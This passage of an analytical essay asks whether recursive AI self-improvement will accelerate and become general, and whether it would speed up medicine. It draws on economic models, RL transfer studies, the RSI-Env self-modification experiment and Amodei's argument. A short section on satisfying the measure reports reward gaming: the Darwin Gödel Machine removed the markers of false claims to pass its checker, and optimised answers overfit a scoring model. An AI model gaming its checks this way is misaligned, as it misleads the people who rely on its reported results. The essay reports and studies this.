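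But the effect could also have grown sharply in recent years without the average showing it. If the first ten points each raised productivity by 4 per cent, the last six must have raised it by about 18 per cent each to reach a fourfold gain, which would be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

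The 15 per cent threshold is just as uncertain, because estimates of A's growth vary widely. The next table shows the threshold for each estimate, with the other figures unchanged.

| Estimated yearly growth in A | Gain in research productivity needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (initial training of small models) | 42% |
| 2.5 times (initial training of the largest models) | 18% |
| 3 times (initial training, the figure that Cunningham and colleagues use) | 15% |
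| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages of development) | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the 9 per cent gain would be above the threshold, so the comparison between 9 and 15 per cent is weak evidence that AI research isn't accelerating by itself. That conclusion is still more likely than not, at least for the period as a whole, because the engineers probably exaggerated.

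Forecasts from the previous year were also cautious. In August 2025, METR reported that AI experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective computing power (algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training computing power) would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong records gave 8 per cent. But both groups made these forecasts before most of the recent growth in the use of AI for research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding with AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

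### Can researchers do without more computing power?

Even if E rises above 1, a shortage of computing power could bring it back down. Researchers test most ideas by training trial models, and Epoch AI estimates that experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024. If AI gave a company a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

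How serious this would be depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Good researchers can choose more informative tests, find mistakes before a run begins, and learn a lot from small models. Better algorithms also reduce the computation each trial needs, so the same chips can run more trials. But some methods that work in small models fail in large ones. If researchers have to test ideas on models as large as the best current ones, a useful experiment will need more computation as AI improves.

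In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from leading AI companies to test whether researchers and computing power are substitutes or complements. They examined how the companies' use of each changed as relative prices changed. In one version of their analysis, the two looked like substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of the leading models, the two looked like complements, meaning that more of one helped little without more of the other. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

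As a cheap way to learn more, they suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. An experiment that gave teams random amounts of each would provide better evidence but would be expensive.

A shortage of computing power for the final training run could also limit progress. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. In an extreme example, capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training computing power. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because T is still 100. An AI that discovered such algorithms would need more chips to benefit from them.

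But companies may have found these algorithms because they were building ever larger models and had little reason to look for any other kind. If the supply of chips were fixed, AI researchers might look for methods that make better use of them. There's some precedent in universities, where researchers with small budgets already work on small training runs.

A company can also buy more chips with the money that its AI earns. This economic feedback loop could make progress accelerate even when better algorithms alone would not. It would be slower than a software loop because people have to build the chips, data centres and power supplies. Politics may slow it further. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

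### Human judgement and data

AI may also speed up some parts of research much more than others, and the steps that people still do then limit the overall pace. Choosing promising experiments may be one such step, since skill at it is harder to test than the speed of a program. When Anthropic compared AI and human choices about research, Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. But choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than deciding which project could lead to a major breakthrough.

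METR found that AI agents also run out of ideas quickly on a narrower task, speeding up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. People who worked on it estimated that each 1 per cent gain in speed cost about $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars on a run. Cunningham compares this to picking apples, with the agents quickly taking the low fruit and then struggling to reach the rest. The result comes from a single agent run on one task, so better agents may well do more.

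Researchers disagree about whether data will be a bottleneck. Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. If he is right, an AI that only invents better algorithms will miss most of the gains. Anson Ho and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage less likely. The risk of a bottleneck also depends on which data a company needs. Filtering out bad text helps only once, but AI could keep creating new exercises for models to practise on, especially when a program can check the answers.

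### Delay and frontier hardening

An acceleration could also be real but slow, or end before it reached superintelligence. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* describes a model of both possibilities. It centres on a reproduction number, much like the one that epidemiologists use to judge whether an infection will spread:

R = χ × a / σ

- a is the gain in research productivity that a small improvement in AI could bring.
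- χ is the share of this gain, from 0 to 1, that survives testing and training and reaches the next AI system.
- σ is "frontier hardening", the rate at which further progress gets more difficult.

For example, suppose an improvement in AI could make research 6 per cent more productive, but only half of this gain takes effect. If the next improvement is 2 per cent harder to make, R is 0.5 × 6 / 2, or 1.5. Since R is greater than 1, small gains lead to larger ones. This condition is closely related to the condition that E is greater than 1.

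The delay before an improvement reaches the next system limits how fast the gains can grow, but it doesn't determine whether R is above 1. If R is 2 and the delay is six months, an improvement's effect can double at most once every six months. Adding chips or researchers can't make it double faster unless they also shorten the delay.

In the model, progress gets harder as AI approaches the limit of what current methods can achieve. Halfway to the limit, σ is twice its starting value, and nine-tenths of the way there, it is ten times its starting value. This frontier hardening eventually brings R below 1, and the acceleration stops. A new scientific idea could move the limit and start another period of acceleration.

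The next table gives the model's results for different values of a. AGI is halfway to the limit, superintelligence is four-fifths of the way, and the delay is always six months.

| Value of a | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. The 24 years come from expert surveys that put AGI at around 2050, and the values of a are not based on data. Still, the table shows that feedback can bring superintelligence much sooner even without a self-sustaining acceleration. When a is 0.5, R never reaches 1, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. When a is 6, the acceleration ends about two-thirds of the way to the limit, before AI reaches superintelligence, but by then AI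 has improved so much that the remaining distance takes little time.

An industry can also pass the threshold before any single company does. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.8 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published research, tools and former employees. Neither company could sustain an acceleration on its own, but together they have an R of 1.2.

A graph of AI progress cannot reliably show whether R has risen above 1. Companies can make rapid progress by spending more while R is still below 1, and when R first rises above 1, the extra growth may be too slow to notice. Outsiders would need to know how much research the AI systems do and how much companies spend on running them. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what share of research budgets goes to running AI.

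## Does general capability follow from self-improvement?

A self-improvement loop needs only the skills that improve AI, so it could accelerate while other skills lag. In experiments so far, gains in one skill often spread to others, but unevenly, and some skills get worse. The claim about medicine depends on gains in AI research skills carrying over to biology, and I know of no experiment that tests this directly.

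### Two kinds of capability

Cunningham and colleagues model AI-research capability separately from broad capability, the wider range of skills that the economy and science need. In their model, better algorithms raise both, but only AI-research capability feeds back into the search for better algorithms. Self-improvement would therefore continue at the same speed even if broad capability did not improve.

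Algorithmic progress accelerates by itself if the total elasticity E from the previous section is greater than 1. For broad capability to accelerate too, E + S must be greater than 1, where S is what Cunningham and colleagues call the superelasticity. The pass-through is the percentage rise in broad capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent, and the superelasticity is the percentage change in the pass-through for each 1 per cent rise in efficiency. If S is zero, each 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises broad capability by the same percentage, and if S is negative, that percentage shrinks as algorithms improve.

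For example, suppose E is 1.2, algorithmic efficiency grows by 20 per cent a month, and the pass-through is 0.5, so broad capability grows by 10 per cent a month. By the time efficiency has risen tenfold, AI research has sped up and efficiency is growing by about 32 per cent a month. But if the pass-through has meanwhile fallen to 0.25, growth in broad capability, which medicine needs, has slowed from 10 to 8 per cent a month. The superelasticity is then about −0.3, and adding it to E gives 0.9.

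The pass-through might fall because AI needs data that better algorithms cannot supply. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI could surpass people at optimising algorithms while a lack of data holds it back in other practical work. But their best guess for capability as a whole is a superelasticity close to zero. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in training computing power, over many such increases. This gives proponents some support, but the index covers only skills that people have found a way to score, so it is weak evidence about the other skills, which are the ones in doubt.

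A system built only to raise its own benchmark scores might discover a way for models to keep learning after release from very few examples. That would help in any field where examples are scarce, and it would fill the gap in long-term memory, where GPT-5 lost many points on the checklist of human abilities. I think this is the best reason to expect a narrow system to become generally capable, but it depends on a discovery that nobody has made yet.

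### Why checkable tasks should improve first

Much recent progress in AI reasoning comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Scoring has to be quick because the method needs so many scores. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models for 200 steps, with 512 problems in each step and 16 attempts at each problem, or about 1.6 million attempts in total. Computers can easily compare that many final answers with the correct ones, but an expert who spent ten minutes on each would need about 137 working years.

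The scoring also has to be reliable, especially on hard problems. Suppose a model gets 1 per cent of its attempts right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 10 right answers and about 50 wrong ones, so most of the answers the model learns from are wrong.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran into this difficulty when they collected training problems from six fields for *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They kept about a third of their 162,000 mathematics problems but under 2 per cent of their 232,000 science questions. They removed many of the science questions for other reasons, but they also filtered science more strictly because a language model had to judge the answers, which was less reliable than exact matching.

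Some parts of AI research are easier than others. It is easy to check whether code runs faster, but judging a new network design takes expensive training runs. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with speeding up code than with designing networks. The resulting spurt of progress could stall once the harder parts account for most of the cost of research.

Exact checking may matter less than this suggests. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that models trained on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring their answers, improved at mathematics and code nearly as much as models trained on mathematics with exact checks. But such scoring models learn from judgements about which answer is better, and nobody can judge from a written answer alone whether a new molecule will damage the liver.

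### A system that chooses what to improve

Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Env*, a paper from November 2026, let an AI system improve itself and tracked what happened to skills it was not working on. The system began as Qwen3.8-27B, a language model from Alibaba, with a minimal harness that could run commands and summarise long conversations. It then had ten rounds of three hours each:

1. The system reads the records of earlier rounds and decides what to change.
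2. It runs experiments, and may rewrite its harness, train its model on data that it has prepared, or both.
3. It submits a new version. A separate control program, which the system cannot edit, checks that the version runs but not that it is better.
4. The new version takes over and carries on the research.

In one run, the goal was open and the system had to choose a direction for itself. Other runs specified reasoning, knowledge or agentic work, which here means tasks of many steps with a computer's command line and other tools. None of these runs named a test or gave the system any test scores, and all the instructions told it to preserve its other abilities. Qu and colleagues then gave the final versions four tests, with these results in per cent:

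| Goal | GPQA Diamond (198 science questions) | AIME 2026 (30 competition mathematics problems) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks) | SimpleQA (500 factual questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 65.2 | 53.3 | 12.4 | 82.0 |
| Open | 73.2 | 56.7 | 9.0 | 77.2 |
| Reasoning | 69.2 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 80.0 |
| Knowledge | 53.0 | 66.7 | 5.6 | 88.0 |
| Agentic work | 70.2 | 70.0 | 14.6 | 80.0 |

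The system's score with an open goal rose from 65.2 to 73.2 per cent on science questions but fell from 82.0 to 77.2 per cent on factual questions. Its score with a knowledge goal rose to 88.0 per cent on factual questions and fell to 53.0 per cent on science questions. Each system with a specified goal improved on at least one test of that goal, but no system improved on all four tests.

The knowledge run is the clearest case of recursion. The system first rewrote its harness, which raised its SimpleQA score to 85.0 per cent. The new version then wrote 48 training examples and trained the model on them, which raised the score to 88.0 per cent. In the open run, the system made only one accepted change in 29 hours, and it was to the harness. The model's weights did not change, so the gain in science came from using the same model better.

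The study is too small to show how large these effects are. Qu and colleagues report one run for each goal, and a second run might give quite different results. On AIME, 3.3 points equals one problem. With 198 science questions, the usual margin of error is about six points either way, so even the eight-point gain could be partly luck.

Other results also suggest that luck played a large part. The system's mathematics score rose by 13 points with the knowledge goal and 17 with the agentic goal, but not at all with the reasoning goal. In another run, the system had the explicit goal of improving on SimpleQA and could see its scores, yet it finished at 65.6 per cent, far below where it started. Qu and colleagues also had two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, do the improving, but they did not consistently do better. The Terminal-Bench score fell in ten of the 12 runs with open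 or broad goals. Either most of the changes did some harm, or the starting system's first score was high by luck.

### Chollet's 2017 essay

François Chollet gave a more general reason for doubt in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, a 2017 essay. He argued that intelligence is always specialised for a particular body and environment. He asked whether a human brain, which works well in a human body among other people, would survive more than a few days in the body of an octopus. He also pointed out that many people with very high IQs achieve nothing remarkable. In his view, most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions, so a better brain alone would not achieve much.

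Yudkowsky replied in the same year. The usual answer to Chollet's first point is that human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, yet people have walked on the Moon. A specialised brain can evidently still solve a vast range of problems that our ancestors never faced. The no-free-lunch theorem, which Chollet also cited, gives his argument little support because the world is full of patterns.

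His point about environments still holds despite this reply. A system learns from the results of what it can try. An AI in a data centre can run millions of programs, but it can't experiment on cells unless somebody connects it to a laboratory. It could still become good at biology, but redesigning its own code may not be enough to get it there.

### Learning from its own output

A related objection is that a system training on its own output gains no new information about the world. Information theory has an exact version, called the data-processing inequality. Suppose that W is the world, D is the data people collected about it, M is a model trained only on D, and M′ is a second model trained only on what M writes. Then

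I(W; M′) ≤ I(W; M) ≤ I(W; D),

where I(W; M) measures how much M reveals about W. Each step can lose information but cannot add any. If the data contain no clue about whether a drug raises blood pressure, the model can write a million essays about the drug and its successor will still not know.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when each model in a series is trained on the previous model's output, the models can lose information from the original data, which they called model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write new text, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. When prompted with a passage about church architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

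When each model learns only from text written by the previous one, rare information disappears first. If a model mentions a certain disease in 1 per cent of the texts it writes, there is a 37 per cent chance that a set of 100 texts will not mention it at all. A successor trained only on that set would learn nothing about the disease, and neither would later models trained the same way.

Developers can avoid this kind of collapse by keeping the original data. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the old data with adding to it. In a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each new dataset replaces the last. If the new data are added to the old, each generation contributes less error than the last (1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on), and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's error. Shumailov's models also deteriorated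 much less when a tenth of the original data stayed in the training set.

The information argument has two more serious gaps. First, it accounts for how much information is available but not for whether anyone can use it. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, yet AlphaZero had to play millions of games to find good moves. Mathematics is similar, because the axioms determine whether a proof is valid. A system can therefore become much better at such subjects without learning any new facts about the world.

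Second, the inequality applies only if no new information enters the chain from outside. A checker that accepts or rejects an answer adds at most one bit of information each time, and a laboratory experiment can add much more. The objection would not apply to a system that ran its own experiments, but that system would learn only as fast as the experiments allowed. Biology needs a lot of information from laboratory experiments, and AI research needs less because most of its experiments run on computers.

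### Satisfying the measure instead of the aim

A system may also learn to satisfy its checker without achieving what the checker is meant to measure, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it removed the markers of false claims. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured this effect in 2022. They optimized a model's answers to score well on one scoring model and used a second to represent the true aim. The first score kept rising, while the second rose and then fell.

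Simply picking the answer that a scoring model rated highest, out of many, gave a true score that roughly followed the formula d × (a − b × d), where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the answering model's usual ones, and a and b are constants. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to zero when d is 10. Past the peak, selecting harder for a high score makes the answers worse. A better measure helps, since a larger scoring model delays the decline.

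This matters for generality because broad aims are the hardest to measure. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but nobody has one that checks whether a system has become good at biology. An AI that optimised a set of biology benchmarks might score very well without becoming a better biologist. The best safeguard is to test it on things it has never tried to optimise, as Qu and colleagues did.

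### Does training on mathematics help with other tasks?

The case for generality rests partly on experiments in which a model trains on one subject and improves at others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of the model Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. Another learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating worked solutions from a larger model.

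The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved from 29.7 to 40.6 per cent on programming and from 42.6 to 57.7 per cent on the GPQA science questions. Its ability to follow instructions hardly changed. The copy trained to imitate worked solutions also improved at science, but its score fell to 21.9 per cent on programming and from 69.2 to 42.3 per cent on following instructions. More than 20 models from other developers showed a similar contrast. This suggests that a self-improving system would keep more of its general ability if it learned by trial and error than if it copied solutions.

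The size of the benefit is less certain. Huan and colleagues summarise it with a transferability index, which divides the average percentage gain on other tests by the average percentage gain in mathematics. The index for other reasoning tasks is very high, at about 80, but most of that comes from a single planning test, on which the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 per cent. Without that test, the index is about 15.

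Cheng, Huang and colleagues later gave the same planning test to the same untrained model, which scored 54.3 per cent. After training on mathematics problems from Huan's collection, their model scored 66.1 per cent, close to Huan's result. The two teams' results differ mainly in the untrained model's score, so much of the large gain may come from how each team ran or marked the test.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues also trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematics problems. On many tests outside mathematics, one model's score rose while the other's fell.

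| Test | Qwen, before and after | Gemma, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Competition programming | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| GPQA Diamond science questions | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Use of software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Healthcare questions | 36.1 → 37.0 | 39.2 → 38.7 |

Gemma had also improved much less in mathematics, so it had less to transfer. The healthcare questions are the closest to medicine, and training on mathematics barely changed either model's score on them.

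One of Qwen's failures shows how a skill can get worse. The task was to use a software tool to look up five facts about axolotls. The untrained model made one correct request. The trained model made the same request, then invented the rest of the conversation and repeated the request several times, so it failed the test. It could still use the tool, but it had picked up a habit of continuing after the correct request.

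Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained separate copies of a model on 3,000 problems from each of six fields. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose whichever field a copy trained on, though they rose less on the hardest mathematics and programming tests. Scores on logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and questions about tables rose mainly after training on the same kind of problem. Two models that other teams had trained mostly on mathematics solved about 1 per cent of a set of logic puzzles, while a model of the same size trained on all six fields solved 39 per cent.

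Smaller studies partly agree. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on any of four subjects raised a small model's mathematics score by about 20 points, but training on the other subjects hardly changed its logic and puzzle scores. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026), training a model only on puzzles after its initial training raised its ceiling on very hard mathematics from 16 to 36 per cent. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on mathematics improved performance on puzzles but worsened coding. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that training on mathematics had a negligible effect on other subjects and made larger models worse at logic puzzles.

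Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that models improve so easily at mathematics because their training data already contains a great deal of it, and almost any practice in reasoning helps them use it. If so, a model that improved at AI research might also get better at textbook biology, which its training data also covers. It would gain much less in areas where that data lacks the necessary knowledge, and much of the knowledge that medicine needs doesn't exist yet.

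### New abilities or better use of old ones?

If training only helps a model to use what it already knows, repeating the process may soon stop producing gains. Researchers test whether training is limited in this way by giving a model many attempts at each problem. A model with a 0.1 per cent chance of solving a problem will nearly always fail at the first attempt, but has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. The test can therefore detect abilities that a model has but rarely uses.

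On a set of competition problems from 2024, Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that training raised Qwen's score on a single attempt from 16 to 33 per cent. With 1,024 attempts, however, the untrained model solved 90 per cent of the problems and the trained model 83 per cent. Training made Qwen more reliable but slightly narrowed the range of problems it could solve. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the untrained model rarely solved, training raised the score from 4 to 10 per cent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024.

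They explain both results with a theory in which a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose it uses strategy A 60 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent. In the idealised theory, training on problems that A and B solve equally well would raise their shares to 67 and 33 per cent and eliminate C. The model would then do better on similar problems that need B and fail on those that only C solves, though it had learned no new strategy.

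Reinforcement learning may sometimes add abilities that the original model lacked. About 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the untrained model at the same question. Some of these strategies may have been new, but 16 attempts are too few to rule out that the untrained model occasionally used them. Cheng, Hao and colleagues also found that training let their models solve logic puzzles that the original models could not, even with many attempts. Whether reinforcement learning can keep adding abilities over many rounds is still unknown.

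### Do benchmark scores rise together?

Proponents can also point out that models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Epoch AI ranked models on many benchmarks and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. This agreement allows Epoch to combine 41 benchmarks into a single capabilities index.

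The figures partly reflect the passage of time. Epoch AI notes that a model from 2026 will beat one from 2023 at almost any task, which raises the correlation even between largely unrelated skills. Models released in the same month may differ much more in what they are good at.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for patterns in benchmark scores that overall ability doesn't explain. It finds one possible pattern, of borderline statistical significance, in which models are better at agentic tasks but worse at vision and perhaps mathematics than their overall ability would suggest. The pattern is called "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models.

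One general factor explains most of the differences between models, but it need not be a general ability inside each model, because companies usually improve many things at once. If a company doubles its computing power and also buys new training data in law, chemistry and programming, all its scores will rise together, even if progress in one subject does nothing for the others. The scores of a self-improving system that worked only on AI research would not rise together in this way, because nobody would be adding training data in the other subjects.

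### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test would let a system improve its own AI-research skill for several generations without any new biological data or feedback. After each generation, testers would ask it to predict the results of biological experiments that nobody had yet run, and measure how many examples it needed to learn an unfamiliar problem. They would compare it with a second system that had the same computing power but did not improve itself.

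If general capability follows from self-improvement, each tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency should improve the predictions by about as much as the last. Later versions should also need less data. For example, the first version might need 10,000 tested molecules to predict toxicity well, and the fifth only 1,000. If the fifth still needed nearly 10,000 while its AI-research scores had risen sharply, the critics would be right about the gap between AI-research skill and general capability.

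Such an experiment needs hidden tests and versions that take over from each other, and RSI-Env already has both. The experiment would also need many repeated runs, much larger tests and more than two generations of real improvement. Waiting for the biological results would probably take longer than all the computing.

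## Why would more capable AI speed up medicine?

Dario Amodei, who worked in biology and neuroscience before he co-founded Anthropic, expects AI to speed up progress in medicine about tenfold. He accepts that even an AI that was good at biology would have to wait for cells to grow and for patients to respond. He made the fullest case for the speedup in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), arguing that a few inventive people have produced most of the progress in biology, so millions of inventive AI systems could produce far more. There is fairly good evidence that talent matters, but much less that discoveries quickly become treatments.

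### Amodei's argument

Amodei's argument starts with what he calls powerful AI, which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could do anything a person can do through a computer, including running laboratory equipment. There would be millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

1. About one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are broad tools, such as CRISPR (a method of editing genes), CAR-T (immune cells that doctors re-engineer to attack cancer) and mRNA vaccines.
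2. Very few researchers make these discoveries, and often the same people make several. This suggests that skill matters more than long random searches.
3. Powerful AI would supply much more of that skill. It would act as a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, directs robots or human assistants to carry them out, and invents new methods.
4. Many of the discoveries do not depend on each other, so AI systems could work on them at the same time. The rate could therefore rise tenfold or more.
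5. Everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from these discoveries, so it would speed up too.

Amodei estimates that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten by raising the rate of major discoveries from one a year to ten. At the higher rate, 50 discoveries would take five years and 100 would take ten.

The result depends heavily on the last step. Suppose major discoveries account for half of all progress and come ten times faster, while the other half continues at its old speed. Overall progress is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times as fast, and a decade brings 55 years of progress. The gain could be smaller if the stages follow one another. If discovery takes half of the time from first idea to finished treatment, and only discovery gets ten times faster, the whole process still takes 55 per cent as long as before. A decade then brings about 18 years of progress.

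The tenfold figure is less extreme than it sounds. A million copies working at ten times human speed could do the thinking of ten million people, and at a hundred times human speed, of a hundred million. *Levers for Biological Progress*, Niko McCarty's reply to Amodei, puts the number of life science researchers in the United States at just over 500,000. If all the copies worked on biology, Amodei would be expecting 20 to 200 times as much thinking as those researchers do to produce only ten times as many discoveries.

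### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei expects this because of the economic idea of marginal returns, the extra output from adding a little more of one resource while everything else stays the same. An air force with no spare planes, for example, gains little from hiring more pilots. He suggests treating intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. Returns to intelligence are high while good ideas are scarce and fall once something else is scarcer. He names five things that could become scarcer than good ideas.

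| Limiting factor | Effect on medical research | How AI might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cell experiments can take weeks, animal experiments months, and studies of people years or decades | Run many experiments at once, or replace animals with better cell models |
| Need for data | Biologists have plenty of data, but little that isolates one cause from thousands of others | Invent better measuring tools |
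| Intrinsic complexity | Some systems are chaotic, or too tangled to change in a predictable way | Invent tools that act precisely on one part |
| Constraints from people | Laws, bureaucracy and habits slow things down, and a well-behaved AI would not break the law | Help to improve the system of clinical trials |
| Physical laws | Nothing can break them | None |

Complexity can limit even an unlimited intelligence. *The Power of Intelligence* illustrates this with chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the forecast by only ten days. But a doctor can often control what she can't predict. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* gives the example of an expert pinball player, who keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it. Similarly, nobody can forecast the blood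 sugar of a person with diabetes for next Tuesday afternoon, but an insulin pump can measure it every few minutes and correct it.

McCarty thinks the first three factors matter more than Amodei allows, at least for now. Human cells divide about once a day, and copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells can take a week. Nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli*, so biologists have to test it. When researchers deleted an important gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40 per cent of the animals died soon after birth and the rest seemed normal, which nobody could have worked out by thinking alone.

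McCarty also sees a circular problem. AI needs better data to model cells well, and getting that data requires faster and cheaper experiments, which AI might help biologists design. He thinks experiments could become much faster. A salt-marsh bacterium doubles in 9.4 minutes, while *E. coli* takes about 20. The price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to $0.10, though it has stopped falling since 2020. This partly supports Amodei, who expects obstacles to limit what AI can do at first, but expects AI to find ways around them later. The two disagree mostly about how long that would take.

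### Would much smarter AI help much more?

Amodei's argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion. In a footnote, he writes that powerful AI will probably be used to create even more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than one might imagine because the returns to intelligence diminish. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a discovery takes four years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments. Faster thinking could save at most four years, because the experiments would still take one.

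| Who does the thinking | Thinking | Waiting | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 years | 1 year | 1 |
| AI that thinks 10 times as fast | 0.4 years | 1 year | 3.6 times |
| AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast | 1.5 days | 1 year | 5 times |
| The same AI, if it needs only half the experiments | 1.5 days | 6 months | 9.9 times |

The first tenfold gain in speed saves more than three and a half years. The next hundredfold gain saves less than five months.

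Waiting also explains why Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although the first is at least as fast on average. He argues in the essay that some delays cannot be shortened, because researchers have to repeat experiments and learn from each round. In the example, no discovery arrives in the first year, however fast the AI thinks. After that, hundreds could arrive together if they did not depend on each other, but a chain of ten discoveries, each needing the one before, would still take ten years.

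Readers on LessWrong, a forum where many members expect very rapid AI progress, replied that Amodei assumes AI stops improving at an arbitrary point. He seems to imagine a million systems that are slightly smarter than the best people and perhaps a hundred times as fast, and that stay at that level for up to ten years. One reader saw no argument that progress should stop near the level of top humans. Another pointed to the footnote, but doubted that anyone could be confident these bottlenecks were unavoidable. Such systems could put more thought into the problem than civilisation has put into any topic. They might design nanotechnology, or robots that run experiments faster.

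The footnote gives a reason for the stopping point, so the choice is not entirely arbitrary. But the reason is good only if smarter AI cannot reduce the waiting, and Amodei himself expects that it will. This matters because halving the number of experiments helps more than thinking 100 times as fast, as the last row of the table shows. Nobody has measured how many biological experiments a much better mind could do without, but McCarty's examples suggest that at present it would still need most of them.

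Amodei has since put more emphasis on self-improvement. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that the loop in which AI helps build better AI "has already started, and will accelerate rapidly". This is consistent with the footnote, since AI could improve very quickly while medicine advanced only as fast as its experiments allowed. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the essay reads him as expecting the returns to fall early enough that other factors matter more.

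### Does repeated success show skill?

Luck alone can't explain why the same people make several major discoveries. If 10,000 laboratories had equal chances of making each of 50 discoveries, the chance that even one laboratory would make two or more would be only about 12 per cent. So the chances are not equal, but they could differ because of money, equipment or reputation as well as skill.

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work, which helps them do more of it. He called this the Matthew effect. In 2018 Thijs Bol and colleagues measured one form of it by comparing young Dutch researchers who had scored just above the cut-off for a grant with those who had scored just below it. The two groups were about equally promising, but over the next eight years the winners collected more than twice as much research money.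 The terms of the funding may matter too. In 2011 Pierre Azoulay and colleagues reported that biologists with long, flexible grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists with ordinary government grants.

A 2016 study by Roberta Sinatra and colleagues gives Amodei better support. They modelled a paper's citations as Q × p, where p is luck, which varies from paper to paper, and Q is specific to the scientist. Q stayed roughly constant over a career, and a scientist's most cited paper was as likely to be an early one as a late one. If fame and money were the main causes of success, Q should rise after a big discovery. But a high Q could also reflect a lasting advantage, such as a post at a rich university, and citations are only a rough measure of discovery.

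Skill therefore probably explains part of the pattern, but an AI in a data centre may not have that skill. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment. Rodriques thinks people will stay closely involved until a robot can pick up a dish and notice an unexpected oily film.

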